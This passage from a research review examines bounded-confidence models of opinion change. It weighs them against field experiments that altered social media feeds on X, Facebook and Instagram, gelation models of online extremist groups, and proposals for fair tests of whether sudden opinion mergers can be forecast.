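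Starnini and colleagues also describe studies in which people's relative confidence, not the difference between their opinions, determined whether they compromised or adopted the other person's answer. By contrast, they cite a 2021 experiment about redistributing wealth as support for bounded confidence. In it, people who felt close to a peer were more likely to converge with them. But feeling close to someone is not the same as having a similar opinion, so the experiment supports a social version of the idea more than a bound measured on an opinion scale.

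The evidence therefore favours a gradual decline in influence with distance in some settings and little decline in others, and hardly any of it supports a sharp cut-off. If people move a constant fraction of the gap at any distance, two groups in steady contact approach each other fastest at the start, when they are furthest apart. A sudden merger after a long calm would then need a sudden change in who meets whom. A gradual decline is less damaging to the first part of the theory, since minor clusters survived under a smooth rule in Gandica and Deffuant's growing populations. Nobody has tested whether their mergers on a network would still be abrupt under that rule.

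Social media data are the most relevant to the question but the least informative. Among users of the Russian network VKontakte, no curve predicted changes of opinion noticeably better than assuming that friends had no influence. For a set of Reddit discussions on subjects such as abortion and Brexit, the improvement was marginal. In the Reddit forum Change My View, influence was strong and roughly linear, but people go there to debate, and almost all its users held opinions near one end of the scale or the other.

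### Whether distant opinions repel

Thompson and colleagues found no sign of repulsion, which would make sudden polarisation much easier to explain. In all 15 datasets, the fitted curves showed attraction at every distance people encountered.

In *Is there negative social influence?*, Takács, Flache and Mäs (2014) designed an experiment to separate two possible causes of negative influence, disagreeing with someone and disliking them. Pairs of students at the University of Groningen exchanged opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 and could then revise them. In some rounds, the researchers encouraged dislike by telling students that their partner was studying a different subject, having them play a game that tempts players to betray each other, and letting them send a stigmatising message. In the reanalysis by Thompson and colleagues, students who changed their answers still moved towards disliked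 partners, about as strongly as in the other rounds.

A 2024 follow-up, which Starnini and colleagues also describe, found weak evidence of repulsion, but only when strong disagreement coincided with an ideological difference. That combination is routine in political arguments online but uncommon in a student experiment. Thompson and colleagues also fitted one curve to everyone in each dataset, so their analysis could have missed a minority who moved away from opponents.

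Some earlier reports of repulsion may come from averaging the opinions of a person's contacts. Suppose Dan is at 0.5 and has two contacts, at 0.4 and 0.9. He reads only the first and moves to 0.45. A researcher who compares him with the average of his contacts, 0.65, would conclude he moved away from them, although he moved towards the only one he read. The choice of network can matter as much. Thompson and colleagues linked senators who sponsored the same bills and found attraction, while an earlier study that used seating and committee membership found repulsion.

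Tang, Snijders and Flache (2025), in *An Empirical and Simulation Investigation of Bounded Confidence and Negative Influence*, call the evidence for both bounded confidence and repulsion "debatable" and note that laboratory conditions are artificial. They used a statistical model in which friendships and opinions change together, and found in preliminary results that adolescents' taste in music moved towards that of classmates with fairly similar taste and away from that of classmates with quite different taste. But when they simulated the influence they had estimated from real data, the population became only slightly polarised. Even where individuals do push each other away, the effect may be too weak to divide a whole population.

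## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Influence is hard to measure from records of social media use, because people choose whom they follow and which feed they read. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to different feeds by chance, so any later difference between the groups, apart from luck, comes from the feed. None of the experiments below set out to test a bounded-confidence model, but they are the best evidence on whether a recommender changes people's opinions or their links.

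### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, reports the most relevant experiment. In the summer of 2023 they recruited 4,965 active American users of X through the polling company YouGov and paid them to keep to one feed for about seven weeks. Some got the algorithmic "For You" feed, and the rest got the chronological feed, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed. About 85% later said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

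Before the experiment, 3,759 of these people used the algorithmic feed and 1,206 used the chronological one. Random assignment determined who in the first group switched the algorithm off and who in the second switched it on, so the study contained two experiments. The table shows each group's results at the end.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
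|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All four differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, and none of those between the last two are. But the estimates are imprecise. The effect on views of the Trump investigations was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 10.2.

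Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions followed a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off moved the index by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

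Neither switch had a detectable effect on partisanship or affective polarisation. On a measure that combined the two, the estimates were −0.004 standard deviations for switching on and 0.002 for switching off. These estimates are precise, but the measure covers only 3,337 people, 2,278 of whom were Democrats. The changes in political views seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, so the measure includes relatively few of the people whose views changed most.

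Average opinion can also shift without polarisation. If Democrats stayed where they were while others moved to the right, the two sides ended up further apart on the issues without disliking each other more. But the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and the main results are averages, so it is unclear whether the spread of opinions grew.

### Why switching off did not undo the change

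The researchers attribute this result to the algorithm's effect on whom people followed. Among the 2,387 participants whose lists of followed accounts they could collect, those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts.

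To see whether the new follows mattered, Gauthier and colleagues checked participants' chronological feeds at the end of the experiment, including those of people who had been using the algorithm. A chronological feed depends only on whom someone follows, so it separates the effect of links from the effect of ranking. Among people who had switched the algorithm on, the share of posts by conservative accounts in this feed was 9 percentage points higher, an increase of 60%. They would keep seeing those posts if they went back to the chronological feed.

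This is good evidence that a recommender can create links that outlast the recommendation, but weaker evidence that those links caused the asymmetry, because no participant switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already chosen or accepted the algorithmic feed, and they may differ from people who make the effort to choose a chronological one. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other measured characteristics, but the researchers accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute.

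The algorithm could also keep influencing people who switched it off, through others in their network. Most participants used the algorithmic feed before the experiment because it was the default, so someone who switched it off probably still read posts by people who used it, and the algorithm may have shaped what those people thought and wrote.

The table also shows that after seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on held views close to those of people who had used it all along. This is consistent with a limited effect that soon levelled off, rather than the start of a runaway process. However, the two groups were different kinds of users to begin with, so the match may be partly a coincidence.

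### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Earlier experiments only removed an algorithm or some of the content it selected. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. Guess's public affairs school, Princeton SPIA (2023), reports samples of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content, and on Facebook they saw more from moderate friends and politically mixed sources. Their positions on issues and feelings about the other party did not become detectably more or less polarised.

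*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing homophily. In a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, the researchers reduced how much half of them saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and kept the other half as a control group. Like-minded sources supplied 53.7% of the content the control group saw and 36.2% for the treated group. Much of the replacement content was politically neutral, and the share from sources with the opposite leaning rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

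Nyhan and colleagues found no detectable change in any of eight main measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each. The overall effect of switching on X's algorithm was that size, so the two results differ less than they seem to. The survey questions also differed, since Nyhan and colleagues did not ask Facebook users about events as specific as the Trump investigations.

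In bounded-confidence terms, a null result like this has several possible explanations. The new posts might have been outside people's confidence bounds, they might have been inside the bounds but too few to matter, or people might hardly respond to posts at all. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it neither supports nor refutes the existence of a bound.

A third experiment from the same election examined reposting, which could either join groups or divide them in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues. Starnini and colleagues report that showing people fewer reposts had no effect on polarised opinions in surveys. But the experiment changed only the participants' feeds, while everyone else kept reposting as usual.

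The Facebook and Instagram results agree with the second half of the X experiment, in which switching the algorithm off also had no measurable effect. They provide little evidence about what happens when someone first starts using an algorithmic feed. Nyhan and colleagues note that their design cannot capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use, and that adding like-minded content might do more harm than removing it does good. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce political polarisation. This fits their explanation, because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking, but it also removes everything else on the platform.

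### Reranking hostile posts

Other researchers changed the content of feeds more selectively, without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues asked 1,256 American X users to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025). A language model scored political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. The extension targeted posts with at least four of these features.

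The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three as a baseline. The extension then pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of one group, who saw 91% fewer of them than a control group did. It inserted extra hostile posts into another group's feeds, increasing exposure by 23%. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Ratings ended 2.1 degrees higher in the group that saw fewer hostile posts (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1) and 2.5 degrees lower in the group that saw more (0.2 to 4.8). The researchers equate these effects with about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarisation.

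Changing the whole ranking on X or showing people fewer like-minded sources on Facebook had no such effect on hostility. Differences in how much hostile material was removed from people's feeds may explain much of this. On Facebook, the share of uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81%. The posts that Piccardi and colleagues targeted made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed, and the extension removed nearly all of them. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two studies defined hostile content differently and Piccardi and colleagues excluded people who saw little politics.

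*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer trial of five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and others added reliable news or posts likely to interest both parties. Affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five rankings. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

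This effect is small, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey, though dropout did not differ between groups. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw their usual feeds on their phones. But all five rankings had effects in the same direction, and two of these effects were statistically significant individually. Together with the earlier result on X, this makes it fairly likely that feed content affects hostility. A bounded-confidence model has no variable for hostility, so these trials cannot confirm its predictions.

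### Recommended videos

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that resembled YouTube and recruited 8,883 people for the four experiments reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. In the first three, people watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations. In the slanted version, three took the same side as the last video and one took the other side, while the balanced version offered two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

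The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Liberals, for example, chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than under balanced recommendations. Participants' opinions hardly changed. On an index of policy views from 0 to 1, the recommendations made a statistically significant difference in only two cases, both in the same minimum-wage experiment. Conservatives ended 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended 0.05 further to the right. In the fourth experiment, a fixed sequence of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than a sequence that stayed equally extreme throughout.

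The index has the same range as opinions in the Deffuant model, so the two can be roughly compared. When two simulated people whose opinions are 0.1 apart meet and compromise at the usual rate, each moves by 0.05, as much as the largest difference that slanted recommendations made over a whole session. The survey index is not equivalent to the model's opinion scale, and most of the videos' influence may have been common to both versions. Even so, a modeller who treated each recommended video as one meeting would probably make opinions change much too fast.

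Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure or effects on a small, susceptible group. Both matter for opinion cascades, which may follow a long period of little change and depend on a few unusual people.

| Experiment | Sample | Duration | Change | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm on | 1,206 X users | 7 weeks | Chronological to algorithmic feed | Views on policy and news 0.12 s.d. more conservative, no detectable change in affective polarisation |
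| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm off | 3,759 X users | 7 weeks | Algorithmic to chronological feed | No detectable change in either |
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users | 3 months | Algorithmic to chronological feed | No detectable change in issue or affective polarisation |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users | 3 months | A third less like-minded content | No detectable change in eight attitude measures |
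| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users | 7 days after a 3-day baseline | Fewer or more hostile political posts | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X | Up to 6 months | Five alternative rankings | Affective polarisation 0.03 s.d. lower |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 people | One session, 23 minutes on average | Slanted or increasingly extreme videos | Little or no change in policy views |

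### Treated users in an untreated network

All these experiments changed the feeds of scattered individuals and left everyone else's alone. Comparing treated people with a control group shows how the changed feed affects an individual, as long as one participant's feed does not affect another participant. Statisticians call such effects between participants interference.

Participants in an experiment on a large platform rarely affect each other directly. About 231 million people in the United States used Facebook each month in 2020, and roughly 11,700 of them, or one in 20,000, were in the treated group of Nyhan and colleagues. If those people were spread evenly, a participant with 300 friends would have on average 0.015 friends in the treated group. The comparison is therefore sound, but it measures the effect of changing one person's feed while their friends' feeds stay the same. Changing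 everyone's feed could have a very different effect.

A simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose that each week a person moves a fraction a of the way towards a position that the recommender favours, and a fraction b of the way towards the average opinion of their contacts. Everyone starts in the same place, and the favoured position is a distance D away. If only one person gets the new feed, they stop moving when the two pulls balance:

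a(D − x) = bx, so x = aD / (a + b)

If everyone gets the changed feed, the contacts move too and no longer hold anyone back, so x eventually reaches D, the favoured position. With a at 1% and b at 9%, a user who gets it alone ends up a tenth of the way there.

The difference would barely be visible after a seven-week trial, when the lone user would have covered 5.2% of the distance and a member of a fully treated population 6.8%. These values of a and b are invented, and real people have other attachments that would stop them from moving so far. But the example shows why we can't use a small effect or a short experiment to predict what happens when a platform changes the feed for everybody.

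With a confidence bound, changing a whole group's feeds could also have a different kind of effect from changing one person's. In the controlled test by Hernandez and colleagues, the clusters were at 0.5 and 0.83, and the bound was 0.3. Suppose a new feed draws people in the minor cluster 0.04 towards the majority. If it reaches only one member, that person's friends will probably pull them back. If it reaches all of them, the gap falls to 0.29, which is within the bound, so any link between the clusters can start to carry influence. An experiment on isolated individuals would find a shift of at most 0.04, which looks negligible, and would not show that the cluster was 0.03 from the threshold.

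Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their trial did, because less polarised users share posts that are less polarising and because creators would adapt to the new ranking. A larger reduction seems plausible, but they say their design cannot estimate these second-order effects.

### How a sudden jump could escape an experiment

An average can also hide a large change in a few people. Suppose a new feed causes cascades that reach 0.5% of participants and move each of them by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average moves by 0.0015, which is 0.006 standard deviations if the standard deviation of opinions is 0.25. Nyhan and colleagues ran one of the largest trials, and the smallest effect on affective polarisation they could reliably detect was 0.019 standard deviations. With the same power, an experiment on opinions could reliably detect these cascades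 only if they reached at least about 1.6% of participants.

A field experiment could fail to detect even a cascade that affected treated people and controls alike. If a merger spread through a community that included both, both would change their opinions, and the difference between them would stay near zero. Researchers would then attribute the change to events that affected everybody.

The timing of the surveys is another obstacle. Gauthier and colleagues asked about policy priorities and current events only once, at the end of the seven weeks, so they could not tell a sudden shift in week three from a steady drift. Piccardi and colleagues collected about 13 ratings of the other party per person over ten days, but they used these to estimate average effects and did not study groups of connected users.

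The experiments also leave out newcomers, who matter most in the growing-network model. Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), points out that the X experiment included only people who already used the platform often, so it does not show how the algorithm affects new users.

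Results may also depend on when an experiment is run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch from an algorithmic to a chronological feed month by month. The chronological feed increased engagement in about a third of the months, although experiments on people have tended to find a decrease. These results are simulated and concern engagement, not opinions, but they are a reason for caution about any experiment that covers a single summer or election.

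A better test would assign whole communities with few links between them to different feeds, and measure opinions and links every week. Researchers could then see whether a small group stayed stable before suddenly merging with a larger one, and whether this happened more often under one feed. They would need many communities, because each would count as roughly one observation, and almost certainly the platform's cooperation.

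### Lasting links without a cascade

The asymmetry on X could come from a tipping point or from follows that last. In many systems with thresholds, raising a parameter causes a change that lowering it again does not reverse. Lasting follows produce the same pattern without any threshold, because people can follow an account with one click and rarely get round to unfollowing it.

Suppose that, while the algorithm is on, 0.53% of users start following a conservative account each week, each deciding independently. After seven weeks, 3.7% of users will be following one, which matches the difference in the experiment. If 1% of those followers then unfollow each week once the algorithm is off, 93% will still be following after another seven weeks. The weekly rates are invented, but they reproduce the rise and the persistence without clusters, a confidence bound or influence between users.

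A cascade would also require a group of people to hold similar opinions for some time, influence one another, and then move together. The X experiment measured none of this. The new links were mostly one-way, from ordinary users to activists who probably never noticed them. An activist who posts the same message regardless of who follows them is more like the immovable media outlet in Gargiulo and Gandica's model than like a bridge agent.

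## Abrupt changes in real populations and whether they can be forecast

In an opinion cascade on a real platform, a small group would keep a minority opinion for weeks or months. A few accounts with contacts in both that group and a much larger one would then appear, and most of the small group would quickly adopt the majority view. Researchers would have to measure the same people's opinions and links repeatedly to recognise this distinctive pattern.

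The closest real-world records come from online extremist groups. Physicists have modelled the growth of these groups as gelation, in which small molecules join until one clump contains a large share of them. Gandica and Deffuant cite this work as a more specific treatment of how online groups form and break up.

### Extremist groups as gels

Manrique, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Generalized Gelation Theory describes Human Online Aggregation in support of Extremism*, studied groups on VKontakte that supported Islamic State. On 10 January 2015 there were 59 of these groups, with 21,881 followers between them. The number of follows suddenly began to rise around the end of 2014 and kept rising until the middle of 2015.

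The model gives each person a fixed trait between 0 and 1. At each step, the computer picks two people and joins them with a probability that depends on how similar their traits are. If they belong to clusters, their whole clusters join. F is the average probability of joining. With evenly spread traits, F is 2/3 if similar people are more likely to join and 1/3 if dissimilar people are.

In a population of N people, one large cluster appears after about N/(2F) steps. From then on, the share of the population inside it, g, satisfies:

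g = 1 − exp(−2Ftg/N)

where t is the number of steps so far. With 1,000 people and F = 2/3, the large cluster appears at step 750. It contains 18% of the population by step 825 and 58% by step 1,125. Growth is fast because a large cluster has more members for the computer to pick. The onset is sudden, but the cluster still grows from nothing along a continuous curve.

The researchers dated the onset from the sizes of the groups. When a gel forms, the number of clusters of size s should be proportional to s^−2.5, so clusters ten times larger should be about 316 times rarer. The VKontakte groups were compatible with this pattern for three days from 28 December 2014, so the researchers set the onset at 30 December and compared the later growth with the curve.

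Velásquez, Manrique and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden order across online extremist movements can be disrupted*, repeated the analysis for the Boogaloos, a loose American pro-gun movement whose members expect a civil war. They found the movement's Facebook pages by searching for its slang in May 2020 and measured each page's size by its membership. The exponent at the predicted onset was again 2.5, even though this movement had a very different ideology and structure.

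*Shockwaves and turbulence across social media* (Manrique, Huo and colleagues, 2022) shows that an exponent of 2.5 also results when groups keep merging and moderators keep shutting them down, with no single moment of transition. The exponent is therefore weaker evidence of a transition than it seems, and cannot by itself show when one began.

The growth curves are also easy to fit. In the 2017 study, the model's curve accounted for over 80% of the variation in size (r-squared) for each of 32 individual groups. But a straight line accounts for 93% of the variation in the theoretical curve from the onset time to twice the onset time. The study also mentions groups that, unlike the gelation curve, grew by large jumps in very short periods. These groups are the most relevant to anyone looking for sudden mergers, but the study does not analyse them further.

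A good fit is also weak evidence about why people joined. The formula contains F only in the combination Ft/N, so doubling F has the same effect as doubling the number of steps per day. Manrique and colleagues estimated F at 0.336 for the whole pro-ISIS network and concluded that dissimilar people were joining together, but that conclusion depends on how they converted steps into days.

### Merging links without merging opinions

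None of these studies measured whether anyone changed their mind. In the 2017 model, people's traits never change, and in the data, "size" means the number of followers or members. The data show memberships merging, and these only loosely resemble the model's clusters, because each simulated person belongs to one cluster, while the average VKontakte follower followed 2.2 groups.

An opinion cascade shows almost the opposite pattern. In the simulations by Hernandez and colleagues, opinions merged but the communities in the network remained. A cascade could therefore be completely invisible in a plot of group membership, and membership could rise suddenly without a cascade.

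The two theories also differ on the effect of newcomers. *Online Group Dynamics Reveal New Gel Science* (Manrique, El Oud and Johnson, 2021) predicts that groups will not form at all if newcomers arrive faster than a critical rate. In the 2022 theory, that rate is 8F people per step. For 1,000 people with F = 2/3, one arrival every two steps delays the onset from step 750 to about step 985, and more than about 5.3 arrivals per step prevent it. The newcomers arrive unattached and dilute the population faster than clusters can absorb them. In the bridge account, by contrast, newcomers cause the merger, and without them the clusters stay apart. Researchers could test the theories by comparing communities that grow at different rates.

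Studies of the vaccine debate have similar limits. *Rise of post-pandemic resilience across the distrust ecosystem* maps 1,356 linked Facebook pages. The 501 anti-vaccination pages had 7.5 million members, compared with 13.0 million on 211 pro-vaccination pages and 66.2 million on 644 neutral ones, such as parenting pages. The researchers classified whole pages by hand, so a parent who joined an anti-vaccination page out of curiosity counts the same as a committed opponent. *Quantifying COVID-19 Content in the Online Health Opinion War Using Machine Learning* models sudden clustering, but of pieces of content rather than people.

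### Sudden polarisation in surveys

The best-known claim of an abrupt rise in political polarisation concerns division rather than merging. In *Why more social interactions lead to more polarization in societies*, Thurner, Hofer and Korbel (2025) argue that polarisation must jump once people have more than a critical number of close contacts. Their institute, the Complexity Science Hub, dates the jump to between 2008 and 2010 in its summary, *Researchers find possible cause for increasing polarization* (2025).

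The polarisation data are more than 27,000 survey responses from the Pew Research Center in the United States. Between 1999 and 2017, the share of people with consistently liberal views rose from 14% to 31%, and the share with consistently conservative views rose from 6% to 16%. These shares measure how reliably people take the same side across different issues, which can increase without any single opinion becoming more extreme. Together they rose by 27 percentage points in 18 years, which would also fit a steady rise of 1.5 points a year. Evidence of a sudden jump therefore has to come from the surveys in between, and its strength depends on how closely they are spaced.

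The researchers measured changes in friendship by combining 30 surveys of over 57,000 people in Europe and the United States. The average number of close friends rose from 2.2 in 2000 to 4.1 in 2024, with the sharpest increase around 2008. In the model, people prefer friends who agree with them and try to avoid tension within groups of three, such as having two friends who dislike each other. Above a threshold of between three and four close contacts, the modelled society splits into hostile camps. Thurner's informal explanation is that someone with only two friends will tolerate a lot to keep them, while someone with five is more willing to lose one.

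Völker, Corten and Mollenhorst dispute the rise in friendships in their letter *More social interactions, more polarization: The evidence is not there* (2026). Górski, Vaccario and colleagues, in *More connections, higher polarization* (2026), agree that the evidence is inadequate and point to data showing growth in acquaintances instead. They propose that weak ties make people care more about status, which creates hostility. Their evidence compares Spanish school networks with each other, so it cannot show whether polarisation rose suddenly.

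The timing doesn't identify a cause either. Smartphones, social media and a severe recession all arrived at about the same time, and any of them could have changed people's politics. In the model, if a small fraction of the population consists of influencers who act in step, polarisation starts at a lower number of contacts but rises continuously. This weakens the case for a jump on social media, where there are many influencers, although it is unclear how far they act in step.

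Even if Thurner and his co-authors are right, their result does not support the bridge account. Extra connections divide their simulated society because their model includes hostile links. Bounded-confidence models lack such links, and in the simulations by Hernandez and colleagues, new connections unite the clusters.

### Tipping points in a simulated legislature

Macy, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Polarization and tipping points*, simulate 100 legislators in two equal parties, each with positions on ten issues. Legislators move towards colleagues who are similar to them and away from those who are too different. Distance combines disagreement on the issues with party membership. The chance of attraction is:

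P = 1 / (1 + exp(10 × (distance − (1 − α))))

where α is the level of intolerance. At α = 0.3, two legislators at a distance of 0.6 have a 73% chance of attraction, which falls to 27% at 0.8. This is a soft confidence bound with repulsion beyond it.

Polarisation rises sharply when party loyalty passes a tipping point. At α = 0.1, loyalty then has to fall far below that point before the parties come back together. At α = 0.3, they stay apart even if loyalty falls to zero. Physicists call this dependence on past states hysteresis.

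The researchers also added outside shocks, such as a pandemic, as a new issue on which everyone initially agreed. A strong enough shock reunited the parties, but a weaker one became another partisan issue. In one case, a shock of the same strength at the same level of polarisation led to recovery in half of the simulations and deeper division in the other half, so even a forecaster who knew every setting could not have predicted the outcome better than chance.

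The study builds on *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government* (2019), whose model is a set of equations fitted to records from the US Congress. The study itself uses no data on real legislators, and Macy and colleagues make no claim about its predictive accuracy. According to them, the 2019 model had strong predictive power for the voting records of 30 Congresses. One exponent in that model determines whether tipping points exist. If it is below 1, polarisation settles at an intermediate level, and if it is above 1, a small disturbance can determine whether the result is full consensus or full polarisation. Predicting the voting records is a success for a model of polarisation, but Congress has a few hundred members with fixed parties and public votes, and no recommender system determines whom they meet.

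### Other events that look like mergers

Outside events can change many people's opinions or behaviour at once. *Polarization dynamics in science and conspiratorial forums on Reddit* reviews one study in which hostility between groups on Twitter rose and fell with major government decisions about COVID-19. In another, covering 100 weeks of discussion about climate change, hostility from people who accept climate science occasionally spiked and then subsided. The gelation models can include such events by changing F or the number of potential recruits, so a good fit doesn't show that a group grew by itself.

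Rule changes can be just as abrupt. Velásquez and colleagues found no pro-ISIS groups on Facebook, probably because Facebook removed them quickly, and studied VKontakte because it removed them more slowly. If a platform closes a group and its members join another, a plot of the second group's size will show a sudden merger. *Manipulating Collective Opinion through Social Network Intervention* (2025) simulates tipping caused by the platform itself, and adds that even a well-intentioned reduction in interactions between users could shift opinion in ways that are hard to predict.

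A group's opinion can also appear to change because people leave. Suppose a forum has 60 members with opinions at 0.8 and 40 at 0.5, so that its average is 0.68. If 50 of the 60 move to another platform after a ban, the average falls to 0.56. The forum seems to have moved most of the way to the mainstream, although nobody has changed their mind. Researchers have to follow individuals to rule this out.

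Contagion may also cause abrupt changes. *Agent Based Model of Anti-Vaccination Movements* reports sharp bursts of posting and reposting in one American and one Polish case, and attributes them to feedback in which some people's activity prompts activity by others. In a simulation in *Endogenous Changes in Public Opinion Dynamics* (León-Medina, 2019), average opinion changed abruptly after one highly connected person changed their mind. This happened only on networks with hubs, and stronger homophily made it less common. It did not require newcomers or separate clusters.

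| Cause | What a time series might show | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge agents | A small group joins the majority view | New two-way links come first, and the bridge agents' contacts move before other members |
| Outside event | The same | Groups with no links to each other move at the same time |
| Change of platform rules | The same | Many groups change on the date of the new rule |
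| Migration | The same, or a jump in membership | Individuals keep their opinions but change groups |
| Contagion from a hub | The same | The hub moves first, and its followers move whether or not they have contacts in both groups |

### What to watch before a merger

The bridge account implies three things to measure. One is the distance between the clusters relative to the confidence bound, ε. A newcomer can influence both clusters only from a band of opinions whose width is:

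width = 2ε − distance between the clusters

With ε at 0.3, the band is 0.27 wide for clusters 0.33 apart, but only 0.05 wide for clusters 0.55 apart. When clusters are 0.6 apart, the band disappears and no single newcomer can connect them. A minor cluster just outside the bound is therefore at much greater risk than one nearly twice as far away, though both look equally stable. A forecaster can use this difference only if they can estimate the bound.

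The inflow of accounts with links to both clusters also matters, especially relative to the inflow of accounts that link only to the minor cluster and hold it in place. On a platform, the links to both clusters must also allow influence in both directions. Such links may be scarce. The Reddit paper's review includes a study in which Twitter users were three to four times as likely to form new links within their group as across groups, and existing cross-group links tended to disappear.

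Finally, a forecaster could look for communities in the network before opinions move. Hernandez and colleagues used the Louvain method, which sorts people into groups with many more internal links than expected by chance. They applied it only after their simulations had finished, so they did not test whether it gives advance warning. Because the communities survived the mergers, their disappearance cannot be the warning sign. They could instead help identify which people to follow and which newcomers link those people to the majority. Anyone with the simulation code could check this by running the method every few time steps.

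### Why slow recovery may give no warning

In ecology and climate science, researchers look for critical slowing down, in which a system close to a tipping point recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model is:

next deviation = φ × current deviation + random disturbance

The deviation is the system's distance from its usual state, and φ is the fraction of it that remains after one step. As a tipping point approaches, φ rises towards 1. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the disturbances divided by 1 − φ², so it roughly quadruples when φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Successive measurements also become more alike. A forecaster can watch for both changes without knowing what causes them.

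This works when something gradually weakens the forces that hold a system in place. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (2025) distinguishes that kind of tipping from tipping caused by random noise pushing a system out of a stable state, and from tipping caused by conditions changing too fast for the system to adjust. A merger set off by a few chance arrivals is closer to the noise-driven kind.

The members of a minor cluster hold each other in place as firmly the day before a bridge agent arrives as they did a month earlier, so there is no reason for recovery to slow down. In the controlled test at β = 15, about 8.6% of arrivals are initially bridge agents in range of both clusters, and the average wait for the first is about 12 units of time. If arrivals are independent, a forecaster who has already waited 20 units should still expect to wait about another 12.

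Once a bridge agent arrives, opinions in the minor cluster start to spread out. But if one of 25 members moves from 0.83 to 0.74, the standard deviation rises only from zero to 0.018. Errors in estimating opinions from posts would probably hide this increase.

False alarms are also likely, because an algorithm that mostly shows people similar opinions slows recovery from any disturbance, whether or not a merger is near. Slower recovery might still be a useful warning sign when change is gradual, such as when intolerance rises in a legislature. *Critical Transitions in Social Network Activity* (2013) draws on this early-warning literature, but a surge of activity is different from a change of opinion.

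### A fair forecasting test

A fair test would start with fixed definitions. For example, a minor cluster could be a group that makes up less than 5% of the population and whose average opinion has barely moved for eight weeks. A sudden merger could mean that at least half of the cluster's original members move into the majority's range of opinion within two weeks. Researchers would publish these definitions and the model's settings before collecting the outcome data.

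Each week, forecasters would record the probability that each minor cluster will merge within four weeks. Someone who has not seen the forecasts would log outside events, rule changes and migrations. If one news story shifts opinion in 20 groups, those shifts should count as one event, because otherwise one lucky guess could count as 20 correct forecasts.

The bridge model would have to beat several alternatives on the same data. The easiest to beat is the base rate, which gives every group the average chance of merging. Another is a simple trend that extends each group's recent movement towards the majority. If the trend does equally well, the model is only detecting mergers that have already begun.

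A stronger baseline would be a contagion model in which people have a fixed chance of adopting the majority view each time they encounter it, however distant their own opinion. Suppose two minor clusters have equally many links to the majority, but one is 0.33 away in opinion and the other 0.55. The contagion model would give both clusters the same risk, while the bridge model would give the nearer one a much higher risk.

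False alarms matter because mergers are probably rare. Suppose researchers follow 500 minor clusters for four weeks and ten of them merge. If a method flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags 25 of the other 490, only 24% of its alarms are correct, even though it classifies most clusters correctly. A platform that intervened after every alarm would disturb about three stable clusters for each one that was about to merge.

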